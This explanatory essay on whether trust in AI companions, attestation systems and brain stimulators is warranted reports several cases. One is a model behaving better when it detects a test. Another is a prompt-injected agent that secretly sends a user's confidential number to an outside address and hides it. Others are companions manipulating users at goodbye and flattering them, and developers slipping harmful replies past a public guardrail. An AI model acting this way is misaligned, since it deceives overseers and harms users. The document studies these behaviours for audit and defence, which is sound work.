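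If alerts worked even half the time, independently for each account, the chance of none on 12 accounts would be about 1 in 4,000. So something systematic was probably wrong, but new accounts would get no alerts under either explanation, whether the system needed weeks of history or the controls took time to switch on. The testers could separate the two by leaving some new accounts unused for a month and then sending one suicidal message from each. Either way, a parent would have been wrong to rely on the alerts from the first day. OpenAI's answer also doesn't obviously explain the missing crisis referrals, which would have come from the chatbot itself.

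This safety rating was based on outputs, and its only direct consequence was publicity. OpenAI helps fund Common Sense Media, which would be a reason to doubt a favorable review but makes a harsh one more credible. The reviewers also tested as ordinary customers, so they saw what a family would see rather than a version the company had prepared for them.

But reviewers who test as customers can't see what a company keeps private. Suppose a companion maker has a system that should alert staff to suicidal users. The company shows an auditor 20 cases, including 8 in which the system missed the warning signs, but its public report describes only the 12 successes.

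Someone who read only the public report would have too much confidence in the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true. A company that publishes its own summary of an audit can create the same false impression, which is a good reason to let the auditor write the summary.

A certificate can also leave out the reason for a verdict. An auditor might pass a health agent mainly because it can recommend only mild skin creams, and much less because of its safeguards. If the company later let the agent choose heart drugs, that reason would no longer apply, but someone who had seen only the certificate wouldn't know.

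### What short tests miss

Even an honest auditor can miss a rare harm. If she holds 3,000 ordinary test conversations without a serious failure, the rule of three lets her conclude only that failures occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 conversations. A companion that has a million conversations a day could still fail up to 1,000 times daily.

The auditor can learn more from her 3,000 test conversations by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose that 1 in 500 conversations involves suicidal thoughts and that serious failures happen only in those. About 6 of 3,000 ordinary conversations would then involve suicidal thoughts. If all 3,000 did and she found no serious failures, that would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 of such conversations, or 1 in 500,000 overall. This works only if her invented users write much like real ones. It also doesn't help her find dangers nobody has thought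 of. Complaints and the company's incident records are better sources for those.

Some harms take months to develop. A companion might respond well when a new user first mentions suicide, but badly when someone who has expressed despair for months hints at it again. Adam's Law addresses this risk by barring chatbots, by default, from carrying memories of past conversations into new ones with children. Companies that want to change this default for users aged 16 and over need controls to keep the memories from weakening their safety measures.

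An auditor can have a program pose as a user and get through a year of conversations in a few days. This would show whether the companion's replies get worse as its notes pile up, but not what a year of those replies does to a lonely person, because the program can't become attached. To learn that, researchers would need to follow real users, with their consent, and compare them with similar people who don't use a companion.

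Finally, a system may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and reduce their emissions only during those tests. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI model might behave this way without anyone programming it to, because test conversations often look artificial.

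Suppose a companion mishandles 5% of real crisis conversations but detects nine out of ten test conversations and handles those perfectly. It will then fail only 0.5% of tests. Its chance of passing all of 200 tests is about 37%, compared with less than 1 in 20,000 if it couldn't detect any of them.

Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts and, with users' consent, basing prompts on real conversations. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also look for signs that it distinguishes tests from normal use, though these methods are still imperfect. They can also compare the model's responses in tests with a sample of its responses to real users. A large gap would be a warning even if nobody could explain it.

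## Hardware attestation of what a server is running

An auditor who inspects a companion's server in March can't tell users what software it will run in April. Hardware attestation solves much of this problem. Each time the user's app connects, before sending user data, it can check a statement signed by the server's processor that identifies the loaded software. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use versions of this technique for AI features that are too demanding to run on a phone.

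### One private message, step by step

Suppose a user asks her AI companion whether to tell her husband about an affair, and the company behind it has copied the design that WhatsApp uses for features such as summarizing unread messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper that the company revised in October 2026, describes that design in detail. Her question goes through six steps, and she has to trust somebody at each of them:

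1. The server creates a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program and its data from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so an administrator who copies it gets only scrambled data. Here the user trusts AMD, which makes the main processor, and Nvidia, which makes the chip that runs the model.
2. As the software loads, a security unit inside the AMD processor computes its hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character of the program. The software that loads first checks the hash of whatever loads next, and so on up to the companion itself. The user trusts AMD to compute the first hash correctly, and the company's engineers to have left nothing dangerous out of the chain.
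3. The environment creates a new pair of keys for setting up an encrypted connection and keeps the private key to itself. The processor then signs a report that covers the software's hash, the public key and a random number that the user's phone has just sent. It signs with a key that comes from a secret inside that one chip, and AMD's certificates link this key to the company's root key. The user trusts AMD to certify only genuine chips and to guard its root key.
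4. The user's app, which has AMD's root key built in, checks the signatures and the random number. It rejects processors that lack recent security updates. Only then does it encrypt the question, so that nobody without the environment's private key can read it. The user trusts whoever wrote the app to have made it do all this.
5. Somebody finds out what the hash stands for. With a reproducible build, anyone can check that the published source code produces the same hash. The user trusts the people who do this and who read the code.
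6. A public log exposes secret versions. The company has to submit the hash of each version to an outside log, and the app accepts only versions that carry the log operator's signature. WhatsApp's log operator is Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The user trusts Cloudflare not to sign entries in secret, and she trusts researchers to look at the entries.

A company can still release a bad version, but it can't use one without leaving a record in the log. Many transparency logs also use a Merkle tree, in which one short hash depends on every entry, so any change to an old entry shows up in the hash. Meta says WhatsApp's log is a simple list without this structure, so it depends more on Cloudflare's honesty.

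WhatsApp also makes it hard to single out one person. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address from Meta, and the system picks a server without knowing who the user is. An attacker who had broken into one server therefore could not easily send a particular user's messages there.

### What a valid attestation proves

If every check passes, and nobody has stolen the signing keys or corrupted the log, the app has verified that the private key for this connection is inside a genuine processor, in an environment that started with software whose hash appears in the log. That is much more than a privacy policy can establish, but it leaves three important questions open.

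First, the software may be harmful. The processor will sign the hash of a program that forwards everything users confide to an advertiser, as it would for any other program. Isolation keeps the machine's operator out of the program's memory, but it doesn't limit what the program sends over the network, so someone still has to read the code.

Second, the model may give bad advice. Attestation can still help a patient who accepts a health agent because of its trial results. The maker could publish the hash of the version that researchers tested, and her app could refuse to connect to any other.

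Third, the app has the user's question before encrypting it and could secretly send a second copy somewhere else. In most of these services, the same company writes the app and runs the server. Similarly, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) point out in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that nobody can guarantee what happens to an encrypted message once it reaches a phone. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device.

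Attestation mainly makes a company's contract harder to break, whatever the company wants, while most other disclosures are evidence about whether it wants to keep the contract. Suppose, for illustration, that a user thinks there is a 0.4 probability that a companion's maker would sell her chats if it could. If attestation leaves such a maker only a 10% chance of doing so unnoticed, the probability of a sale falls to 0.04. Her confidence that her chats won't be sold rises to 0.96, which is above the 0.9 she needs if a leak would harm her nine times as much as the companion benefits her. If gaps in the design raise the 10% to 30%, her confidence is only 0.88, just below that threshold, so the details of each design matter.

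### Five designs compared

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Google described its Private AI Compute in 2025. WhatsApp's Private Processing began with chat features, and Meta is now bringing the system to its AI glasses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*). Confer is a chat assistant from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents a research prototype that other companies could copy.

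| Design | Source of the hardware's signature | Who checks the attestation | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple; on Google's servers, at least two independent vendors for sensitive components | The user's device | All program files and part of the source code |
| Google | Outside chip makers for the general servers; Google for its AI chips | Google's own servers | Hashes of program files, as of November 2025 |
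| WhatsApp | AMD and Nvidia | The WhatsApp app | Program files, for eligible researchers |
| Confer | Outside chip makers | The Confer app | Source code that anyone can rebuild |
| OpenPcc prototype | Intel and Nvidia | The user's app | Source code that anyone can rebuild |

The designs differ most in who checks the attestation. In the Google design that the security firm NCC Group reviewed in 2025, the phone never received it. The phone relied on a public key built into its software. One Google service held the matching private key and used it only for servers that another Google service, Borg Prime, had approved. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, concluded after 100 person-days that outsiders could get at users' data only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it.

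That result is strong for a user who fears a rogue administrator, but it does little for one who fears that Google itself will change its mind or that a government will force it to. The reviewers consider Google's power unavoidable because the AI chips have to work on unencrypted data and Google designs them. That is true of the chips, but changes to the software would at least be easier to discover if the phone itself checked the attestation against program files that outsiders had examined. Google told the reviewers that it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence. The review didn't cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform on which much of the system runs.

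Apple lets outsiders see more by publishing the program files and giving researchers tools to study them. It also builds its devices to reject servers running any other software. *OpenPcc* objects that Apple made the chips, certified them and ran the servers, so users had to trust the company the system was supposed to protect them from. It adds that researchers can inspect Apple's programs but can't rebuild all of them from source.

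Apple has partly answered the first objection. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google's data centers, where the servers use Intel processors, Nvidia chips and a Google security chip. The attestation relies on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data if tampered with, so one dishonest vendor shouldn't be enough to defeat it. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every machine it uses in the Google data centers. It planned to phase in these protections over a summer preview, so early users didn't have all of them. The accounting firm Ernst & Young has also reported on Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which concerns how the company sets up its servers. The setup process is part of the hardware's history, which a hash of the software can't show.

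Confer and the *OpenPcc* prototype do best on openness. Confer's developers publish the server's source code, build it in a way others can reproduce and record releases in a public log. The *OpenPcc* prototype does much the same with processors that any company can buy, and adds less than 10% to the AI chip's computing time. Its developers rate it as fully meeting all seven properties they use to compare systems. That comparison warrants some caution because its summary table lists Google as keeping the operator separate from the hardware maker, which the text contradicts.

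An open design also needs people to examine it, and Apple and Meta can better afford to pay for reviews and reward people who report faults than a small service can.

### How WhatsApp's attestation could have misled users

WhatsApp's system shows how much can go wrong between a sound idea and a sound server. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine it before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Several would have let an attacker read messages while the attestation remained valid:

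- The server loaded some settings after the processor had computed the hash. A malicious employee could have used them to add code that copied every message.
- The hash didn't cover the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its software. An attacker in control of the host machine could have listed a fake device and used it to read the protected memory.
- The app believed what the server reported about its own security updates. A server with old, vulnerable firmware could have lied.
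- The attestation didn't include a fresh random number from the phone. Someone who had broken into one environment once could have reused its attestation on a fake server indefinitely.

All four failures occurred in the second, third and fourth steps of the chain above, and reading the companion's source code would not have revealed them. heise online's *Writing Help* adds that the app originally accepted any suitable AMD processor, including one an attacker had bought and compromised elsewhere. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised processors in an outside log.

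Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly addressed four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. The audit is therefore good evidence about the system Meta launched, but Trail of Bits expects other companies to repeat these mistakes. A small companion maker that builds such a system without an outside review will probably make some of them.

Meta still withholds its models and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) from outside researchers. The app can confirm that a prompt matches a logged hash, so Meta can't quietly give one user a different prompt. But the hash doesn't reveal the prompt's contents. In October 2026, *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on instructions that users would want to know about. Attestation alone would not have revealed them, whether or not they ran inside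 Private Processing. Auditors can fill part of this gap. NCC Group (2025) included the prompt templates for WhatsApp's message summaries in the scope of its review.

### Attacks on the processors

Every step depends on the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly broken its guarantees. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which researchers fitted a device between a server's memory and its main board. Both exploited the fact that current processors always encrypt the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, which lets an observer learn from repetitions. Chip makers can't fully repair this with a software update, because the encryption is built into the processor.

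Researchers used the TEE.fail attack to extract a key that Intel processors use in attestation. Someone with such a key could sign a false report, and an app would accept it as genuine. The attack needs physical access, so machines in closely guarded data centers are safer, as *TEE Anchor* notes. But guards offer much less protection against the operator, who employs them, than against thieves. If the company that writes the software places its machines in another company's data center, as Apple has done, it no longer controls the building.

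*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack that extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors using only software, without physical access to the machine. Each chip derives its signing key from that secret and its firmware version, so an attacker who has the secret could presumably make an outdated chip appear fully updated. An app can protect users by rejecting that whole generation of processors, if its maker acts quickly.

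The chip makers have fixed some of these weaknesses and declined to cover others. AMD issued a firmware update against BadRAM, an earlier attack that tampered with memory modules. AMD and Intel responded to the 2025 attacks by saying they don't promise that their products will resist someone with that kind of physical access. Meta notes that AMD also excludes some side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Nvidia's H100 chips, which WhatsApp uses, don't encrypt their own memory or the links between them, and Meta relies partly on the difficulty of tapping such fast connections.

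Attestation is therefore strong protection against a curious employee, decent protection against a hacker, and weaker protection against a determined company or government that has the machine, skilled engineers and plenty of time. It may be enough for someone using an AI companion who worries about targeted advertising, but a dissident whose government can enter the data center should run a model on her own device.

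### Proof that a guardrail ran

Attestation can also support the narrower claim that a particular reply went through a particular guardrail, a program that checks an agent's messages or actions and blocks the unsafe ones. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for a developer to prove this without publishing the agent.

The developer puts the agent and an open-source guardrail in a trusted execution environment. For each reply, the environment obtains a signed statement containing the hash of the guardrail program and a combined hash of the user's message and the reply. In tests, the user's check caught all 210 attempts to change the guardrail's code, the statement or the reply. The system increased response times by 25% to 38%, with an average of 34%. Renting the server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with about $0.01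 for a basic one.

Proof that a guardrail ran may be weak evidence that a companion's replies are safe. In the same paper's tests, one guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. If it caught the same share of a companion's unsafe replies, the other 46% would reach users with a valid proof attached. A dishonest developer could get even more through, because the guardrail's code is public and the developer can keep rewording harmful replies until they pass. The system also doesn't hide users' messages from the developer. The paper warns against advertising the system as proof of safety, but a companion maker could easily blur the difference between running a guardrail and being safe on its website.

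### Mathematical proofs of a model's answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. The operator of a health agent could use one to prove that a recommendation came from the exact model a regulator had approved, while keeping the model's weights secret. The user would not have to trust a chip maker, because the proof relies on mathematics.

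The obstacle is the time a proof takes. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a calculation by a 13-billion-parameter model in less than 15 minutes, while an attestation in the guardrail experiment took about a tenth of a second. Proof systems may well become much faster, but even an instant proof would not protect the user's privacy, because the server that runs the model can still read her question.

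Homomorphic encryption protects privacy instead, by letting a server compute on data it can't read. It is also slow. *OpenPcc* reports that a system called THOR produces about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 300-token reply would take 25 minutes. Of these methods, only attested hardware is fast enough for a conversation with a companion.

### Statistical tests for a substituted model

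Outsiders can also look for signs, without a company's help, that it answers some requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's open Llama models gave answers that deviated from what the published weights produce. The cause may be compression rather than fraud, but either way users aren't getting quite the model that researchers tested.

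*API-TAIL* (2026) offers a test that needs only the text of the replies and a copy of the advertised model. For each reply, the tester calculates

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

where surprise measures how unlikely the advertised model was to write those words. Honest providers also change settings that make all replies more or less surprising, so the tester first adjusts for a shift in the whole batch. The test then counts the replies with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider would be likely to produce.

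With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time at each of 26 honest services. When a provider swapped the model in a tenth of its replies, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But the test could miss a swap to a model closely related to the advertised one. In one setting, it caught an older version from one host 69% of the time and the same version from another host 0% of the time, even with twice as many requests.

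The false alarm rate in that setting was at most 0.2%. For the first host, a pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 and would raise a user's probability that the service is honest from 0.6 to about 0.83. For the second host, the ratio is about 1, so a pass should leave her probability about the same. In practice, she won't know which substitute a dishonest provider would choose.

A provider could also recognise the test questions and use the advertised model only for those. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concluded that no software-based method could reliably catch a determined provider, and considered hardware attestation the strongest option. *API-TAIL* clearly improves on earlier tests, but it needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a companion whose model is secret.

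Even a perfect test of the replies can't show what caused them, as *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves. Suppose a companion's model would recommend the premium plan in 10% of its replies to lonely users. Software on the server could multiply the probability of those replies by 3 and of all others by 7/9, so that 30% recommend the plan. A model that the company had trained to recommend it 30% of the time would look the same from outside. An attestation that covered only the weights would miss the extra software, so the attestation has to cover the instructions and everything else that affects the reply.

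### When a sealed agent passes on a secret

An agent may need to search the web, book an appointment or order a prescription. Each request leaves the protected environment and may include some of the user's private information. The outside service that receives the request might then learn things about the user that the company running the agent can't see.

In November 2026, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues demonstrated this with invented data in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. A user gave an agent a confidential reference number and told it not to send the number to any outside service. The agent agreed. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours, and the café's web page contained hidden instructions to open a second address that included the number and not to mention doing so. The agent followed the instructions, then reported that the café was open from 7 AM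 to 7 PM.

A valid attestation would not have helped, because the server was running the software it was supposed to run. The researchers propose CORDE, a system that keeps the user's data inside the environment unless the software first declares what it is about to send. Each declaration records the exact contents, the recipient and a stated reason in a log that the user can read. The software sends the data only if the log confirms the entry.

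The log runs in a second trusted execution environment, which numbers each user's entries and signs the latest number, so the company can't remove an entry without leaving a visible gap. The company might also keep two logs and show users the clean one. To prevent this, the user's app checks before the conversation that the agent is tied to one specific log, and later checks that the records came from that log.

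In the café case, the user could find the number in the second request and ask the company to investigate. A separate agent then read the conversation inside the protected environment and identified the web page as the cause. The agent's report to the company left out the number, and the system declared that report too.

Declaring everything slowed the agent very little. The researchers ran 723 tasks that required frequent use of outside services, once with declarations and once without. With declarations, the average time per task rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%, and each declaration took about 43 milliseconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched a declaration. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks in either case. A more capable agent might spend less time on each task, which would make the delay a larger share of the total, but 43 milliseconds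 is hardly noticeable.

CORDE still requires trust in the hardware and in whoever reviewed the code. It doesn't control what recipients do with the data. It also relies on the company caring enough about its reputation to avoid misconduct that users could detect, such as hiding encoded secrets in a declared message. The owner of a malicious web page has no reputation to protect, and could tell the agent to scramble the number before sending it. The log would contain the scrambled number, but the user might not recognise it.

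She might not look at the log. The agent made about 18 outside requests per task, and most people don't read even one privacy policy. The logged reasons wouldn't help her much either, since the one given for the leak was only "execute the model-selected external tool". An app could automatically search the log for names and numbers she had marked as secret and warn her about a match. But the secret would already be out by then, so the declaration would help the next user more than her. To protect her too, the app would have to hold back any suspicious request until she approved it.

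Declarations may be most useful where a companion ought to alert someone, such as a crisis service. OpenAI is working on a related problem for business customers whose data it promises not to keep. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews an automated safety review that, as Shiina and colleagues describe it, can send the company only predefined signals.

They point out that repeated signals could still convey more information together. If each signal had eight possible values, 100 of them could carry 300 bits, enough to spell out about 60 letters. A log of declarations wouldn't prevent that, but it would let a user see that her companion had sent 100 signals about her, and to whom.

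## Companions and neural interfaces that affect the user's own judgement

A log of what a companion has sent helps only a user who is willing to read it with some suspicion, and a year of friendly conversation may have made her less suspicious. Audits, attestations and published code all assume that somebody weighs the evidence with a clear head. Companions and brain stimulators can change how their users weigh it, which creates a problem for warranted trust:

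1. Trust is warranted only if it would fall when the system stopped deserving it, so the person judging the system has to respond to evidence.
2. Some systems can raise their users' confidence directly, whether or not they deserve it.
3. A user's growing trust in such a system is therefore weak evidence that it deserves trust.

Suppose that after six months 80% of people with a trustworthy companion trust it more than they did at first, and so do 70% of people with an untrustworthy one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.14, so a user who was 60% confident that her companion was trustworthy should become only about 63% confident when she notices that her trust has grown. The ratio could fall below 1 if careless makers work harder than careful ones to make their companions charming. This doesn't show that her companion is untrustworthy, and an auditor's report is still as strong evidence as before,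 although she may read a bad report more forgivingly if she is fond of the companion.

There is good evidence for the second premise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, that compared flattering AI replies with more critical ones. Some participants imagined being a person whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Another 800 talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. In both settings, people who got flattering replies became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted the AI more. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement, so the notices that companion laws require are unlikely to help much here.

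### A friend, a sedative and a brain stimulator

A persuasive friend, a sedative and a brain stimulator can all change what someone thinks of them, but they leave her different chances to reconsider. The friend persuades her with words, so she can sleep on the advice, ask her sister about it and learn over the years how often the friend was right. A sedative acts directly on her brain, and she can't reason her way out of its effects. But it wears off, and the next morning she can decide whether to take it again. A stimulator also acts directly, and it may run day and night for years, so she may never get to judge it while free of its effects. An AI companion uses words, as the friend does, but it is available every evening, and its maker can search millions of conversations for the words that keep people talking.

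All close relationships shape judgement. A woman who has been married for twenty years doesn't assess her husband neutrally, but that alone doesn't make her trust unwarranted. Whether trust is warranted depends on whether the influence behind it would weaken if the other party behaved badly. A husband's influence usually would, because he has to live with her afterwards and their friends can see how he treats her. A company can make its companion just as affectionate whatever it does with the transcripts.

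Attachment to a chatbot may also develop differently from attachment to a person. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold to very warm. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Their sadness at ending conversations still grew, and faster with the warm versions, while they felt less understood by the chatbot. The warm versions brought no detectable gain in emotional or social health. Excitement also fades in lasting human relationships, as the researchers acknowledge, but the attachment that replaces it usually does people some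 good.

A month is too short for a fair comparison with a marriage, and much of the sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. A smaller result was that people who used the warm versions felt about 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information. The same researchers ran every version, so the information was presumably no safer with a warm chatbot than with a cold one, and the extra comfort was unwarranted.

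### What companions reply to a goodbye

Companion makers have a commercial interest in users' decisions, above all the decision to stop talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app, 1,200 times in all, and checked each reply to the goodbye for emotional manipulation.

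| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline rate of manipulative replies, 37%, is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies the companion claimed to be hurt, and in some it described grabbing the user by the arm. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. None of its sampled replies was manipulative, so by the rule of three its true rate is probably below 1.5%, and a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

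The test doesn't show that anyone designed these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written to be melodramatic might cling to a user without any instruction from the company. But a company that earns money from longer sessions has little reason to correct that behavior.

In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They stayed for another 16 seconds on average after a neutral reply, and 98 seconds after a reply that included the words "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity kept them there, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment did. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered some kind of manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of these the person said again that they were leaving.

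Customer dissatisfaction probably won't drive out the "one more thing" reply, the tactic that held users longest. When 1,137 other people read such exchanges, clingy and threatening replies made them more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, so it carried the least commercial risk.

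### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Changing what someone believes would be a larger harm than an extra minute of conversation, but it seems to be much harder to do covertly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

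The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, the hidden persuasion would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points. One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to persuade. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. But even among people who did hear the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation.

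The experiment also comes close to the test of warranted trust that Jacovi and his co-authors proposed. The researchers secretly made one group's chatbot less trustworthy and then measured trust, but they detected no fall. People in that group had apparently noticed something, because they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Since so many of them never encountered the hidden arguments, a large fall in trust was unlikely anyway.

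Together, the two studies suggest that a well-timed message can change what a user does in the next minute, while stray remarks over two months hardly change her politics. A companion has far more chances to influence a user than Velez's chatbot had, since her loneliness and the premium plan can come up every night. Neither study tested whether months of such conversations make people trust the company more. For now, a user has most reason to be careful about decisions she makes during a conversation, such as whether to pay for an upgrade or confess to an affair, and she can usually put them off until the next day.

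Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so auditors can detect it by comparing replies to the same prompts over time. The study of goodbyes was a similar audit, and it didn't need the companies' permission. Auditors can also notice persuasion that users miss because they are attached to the companion.

### How a neural interface reads and changes the brain

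A brain stimulator can influence its user without using words, so an auditor has no replies to read. Knowing how these devices work helps identify what the auditor can check instead.

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa et al., 2025) describes implants that turn brain activity into words for people who can't speak clearly. Surgeons place small grids of 64 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Each electrode picks up the electrical activity of nearby cells, and every 10 or 20 milliseconds software counts how often the voltage has crossed a threshold. To decode this recording, a neural network converts the counts into probable speech sounds, and a language model converts the sounds into probable words.

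The cells' average activity drifts over time, so the software has to be recalibrated. The software can subtract the recent average from each new measurement, and engineers can retrain the decoder on new examples. A safety test done last month is therefore only partial evidence about the decoder in use now.

Stimulation sends current the other way. In deep brain stimulation, a device in the chest powers electrodes deep in the brain, and a remote control can adjust it or turn it off, as *Losing Meaning* explains. Doctors use it for Parkinson's disease and, experimentally, for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. A closed-loop stimulator also records brain activity and adjusts its own current. A simple one might follow the rule

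new current = old current + k × (measured activity − target activity),

up to a fixed maximum, where k sets how strongly the device reacts. If the kind of activity that accompanies stiff muscles rises above the target, the current rises until the activity falls again.

A patient with stiff muscles can tell whether the device's target suits her. If the device treats depression, the target is in effect a mood that somebody chose for her, and the device partly causes the contentment she feels when she judges it. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers interviewed raised effects on personality and identity. The paper notes that these effects are especially hard to deal with when patients don't accept that their mental state is harming them.

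### Whether patients notice a change in themselves

Some studies suggest that patients miss changes that other people see. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, Levy, Zurawel and colleagues (2023) looked back at 48 people in Tel Aviv who had received deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease. Before surgery, patients, caregivers and clinicians gave similar ratings of the patients' personality and speech. About 16 months after surgery, caregivers and clinicians reported a decline, while the patients' own ratings had not changed significantly. On a personality questionnaire, relatives' ratings of the patients worsened by 11.7 points and patients' ratings of themselves by 3.7, though the relatives' result was of borderline statistical significance.

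Pham and colleagues found something similar when they tested 40 patients before surgery and three months after. According to *Becoming more oneself?*, close relatives reported that the patients now thought less about consequences before acting, but the patients saw no such change in themselves. Pham's own paper, *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, recommends asking relatives as well as patients.

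However, in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026) gave the same questionnaires to 42 patients and their caregivers, and the caregivers did not report more problems overall than the patients did. The patients were taking drugs that can cause gambling or compulsive shopping, and the study did not examine stimulators. Three patients scored above the threshold for hypersexuality while their caregivers' answers fell below it, perhaps because the patients were hiding it. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, which covered 17 people with stimulators and 15 with drug pumps, patients and relatives agreed that the patients had become less conscientious and more inclined to negative feelings.

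Researchers also disagree about what causes personality changes after deep brain stimulation. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* stresses that Parkinson's disease can itself alter mood and personality. Patients often change their drugs after surgery, too. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) lists the lack of randomised trials among the field's general limitations. Some families in a study covered by *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* felt the treatment had given them back the person they knew before the illness.

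Relatives aren't neutral judges either. A man who can move freely again may start to argue with a wife who has run his life for ten years, and she may call that a change of personality. The evidence justifies asking both of them but is too weak to justify overruling the patient, particularly since all of Levy's patients and caregivers considered the declines tolerable in return for better movement.

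### A password that the user imagines

People also fear that a recording device will pick up thoughts its user never meant to share. Kunz and colleagues tested how realistic this is with four people who had lost clear speech or all speech through motor neurone disease or a stroke. Three of them imagined saying sentences while a decoder translated their brain activity in real time. The decoder got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and between 26% and 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of them tried.

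The decoder could also pick up some inner speech that participants hadn't been asked to produce. When two participants silently counted coloured shapes on a screen, the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as they counted. When the researchers asked participants to think about something such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. Today's implants can therefore pick up fragments of private thought but can't transcribe a whole train of thought.

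The researchers tried two safeguards. For people who attempt to speak aloud, they trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This worked well on recorded data but still needs to be tested in live use. For people who prefer to imagine speaking, the researchers made the system ignore everything until the user imagined a particular keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly detected whether the keyword was present 98.75% of the time, or one error per 80 attempts.

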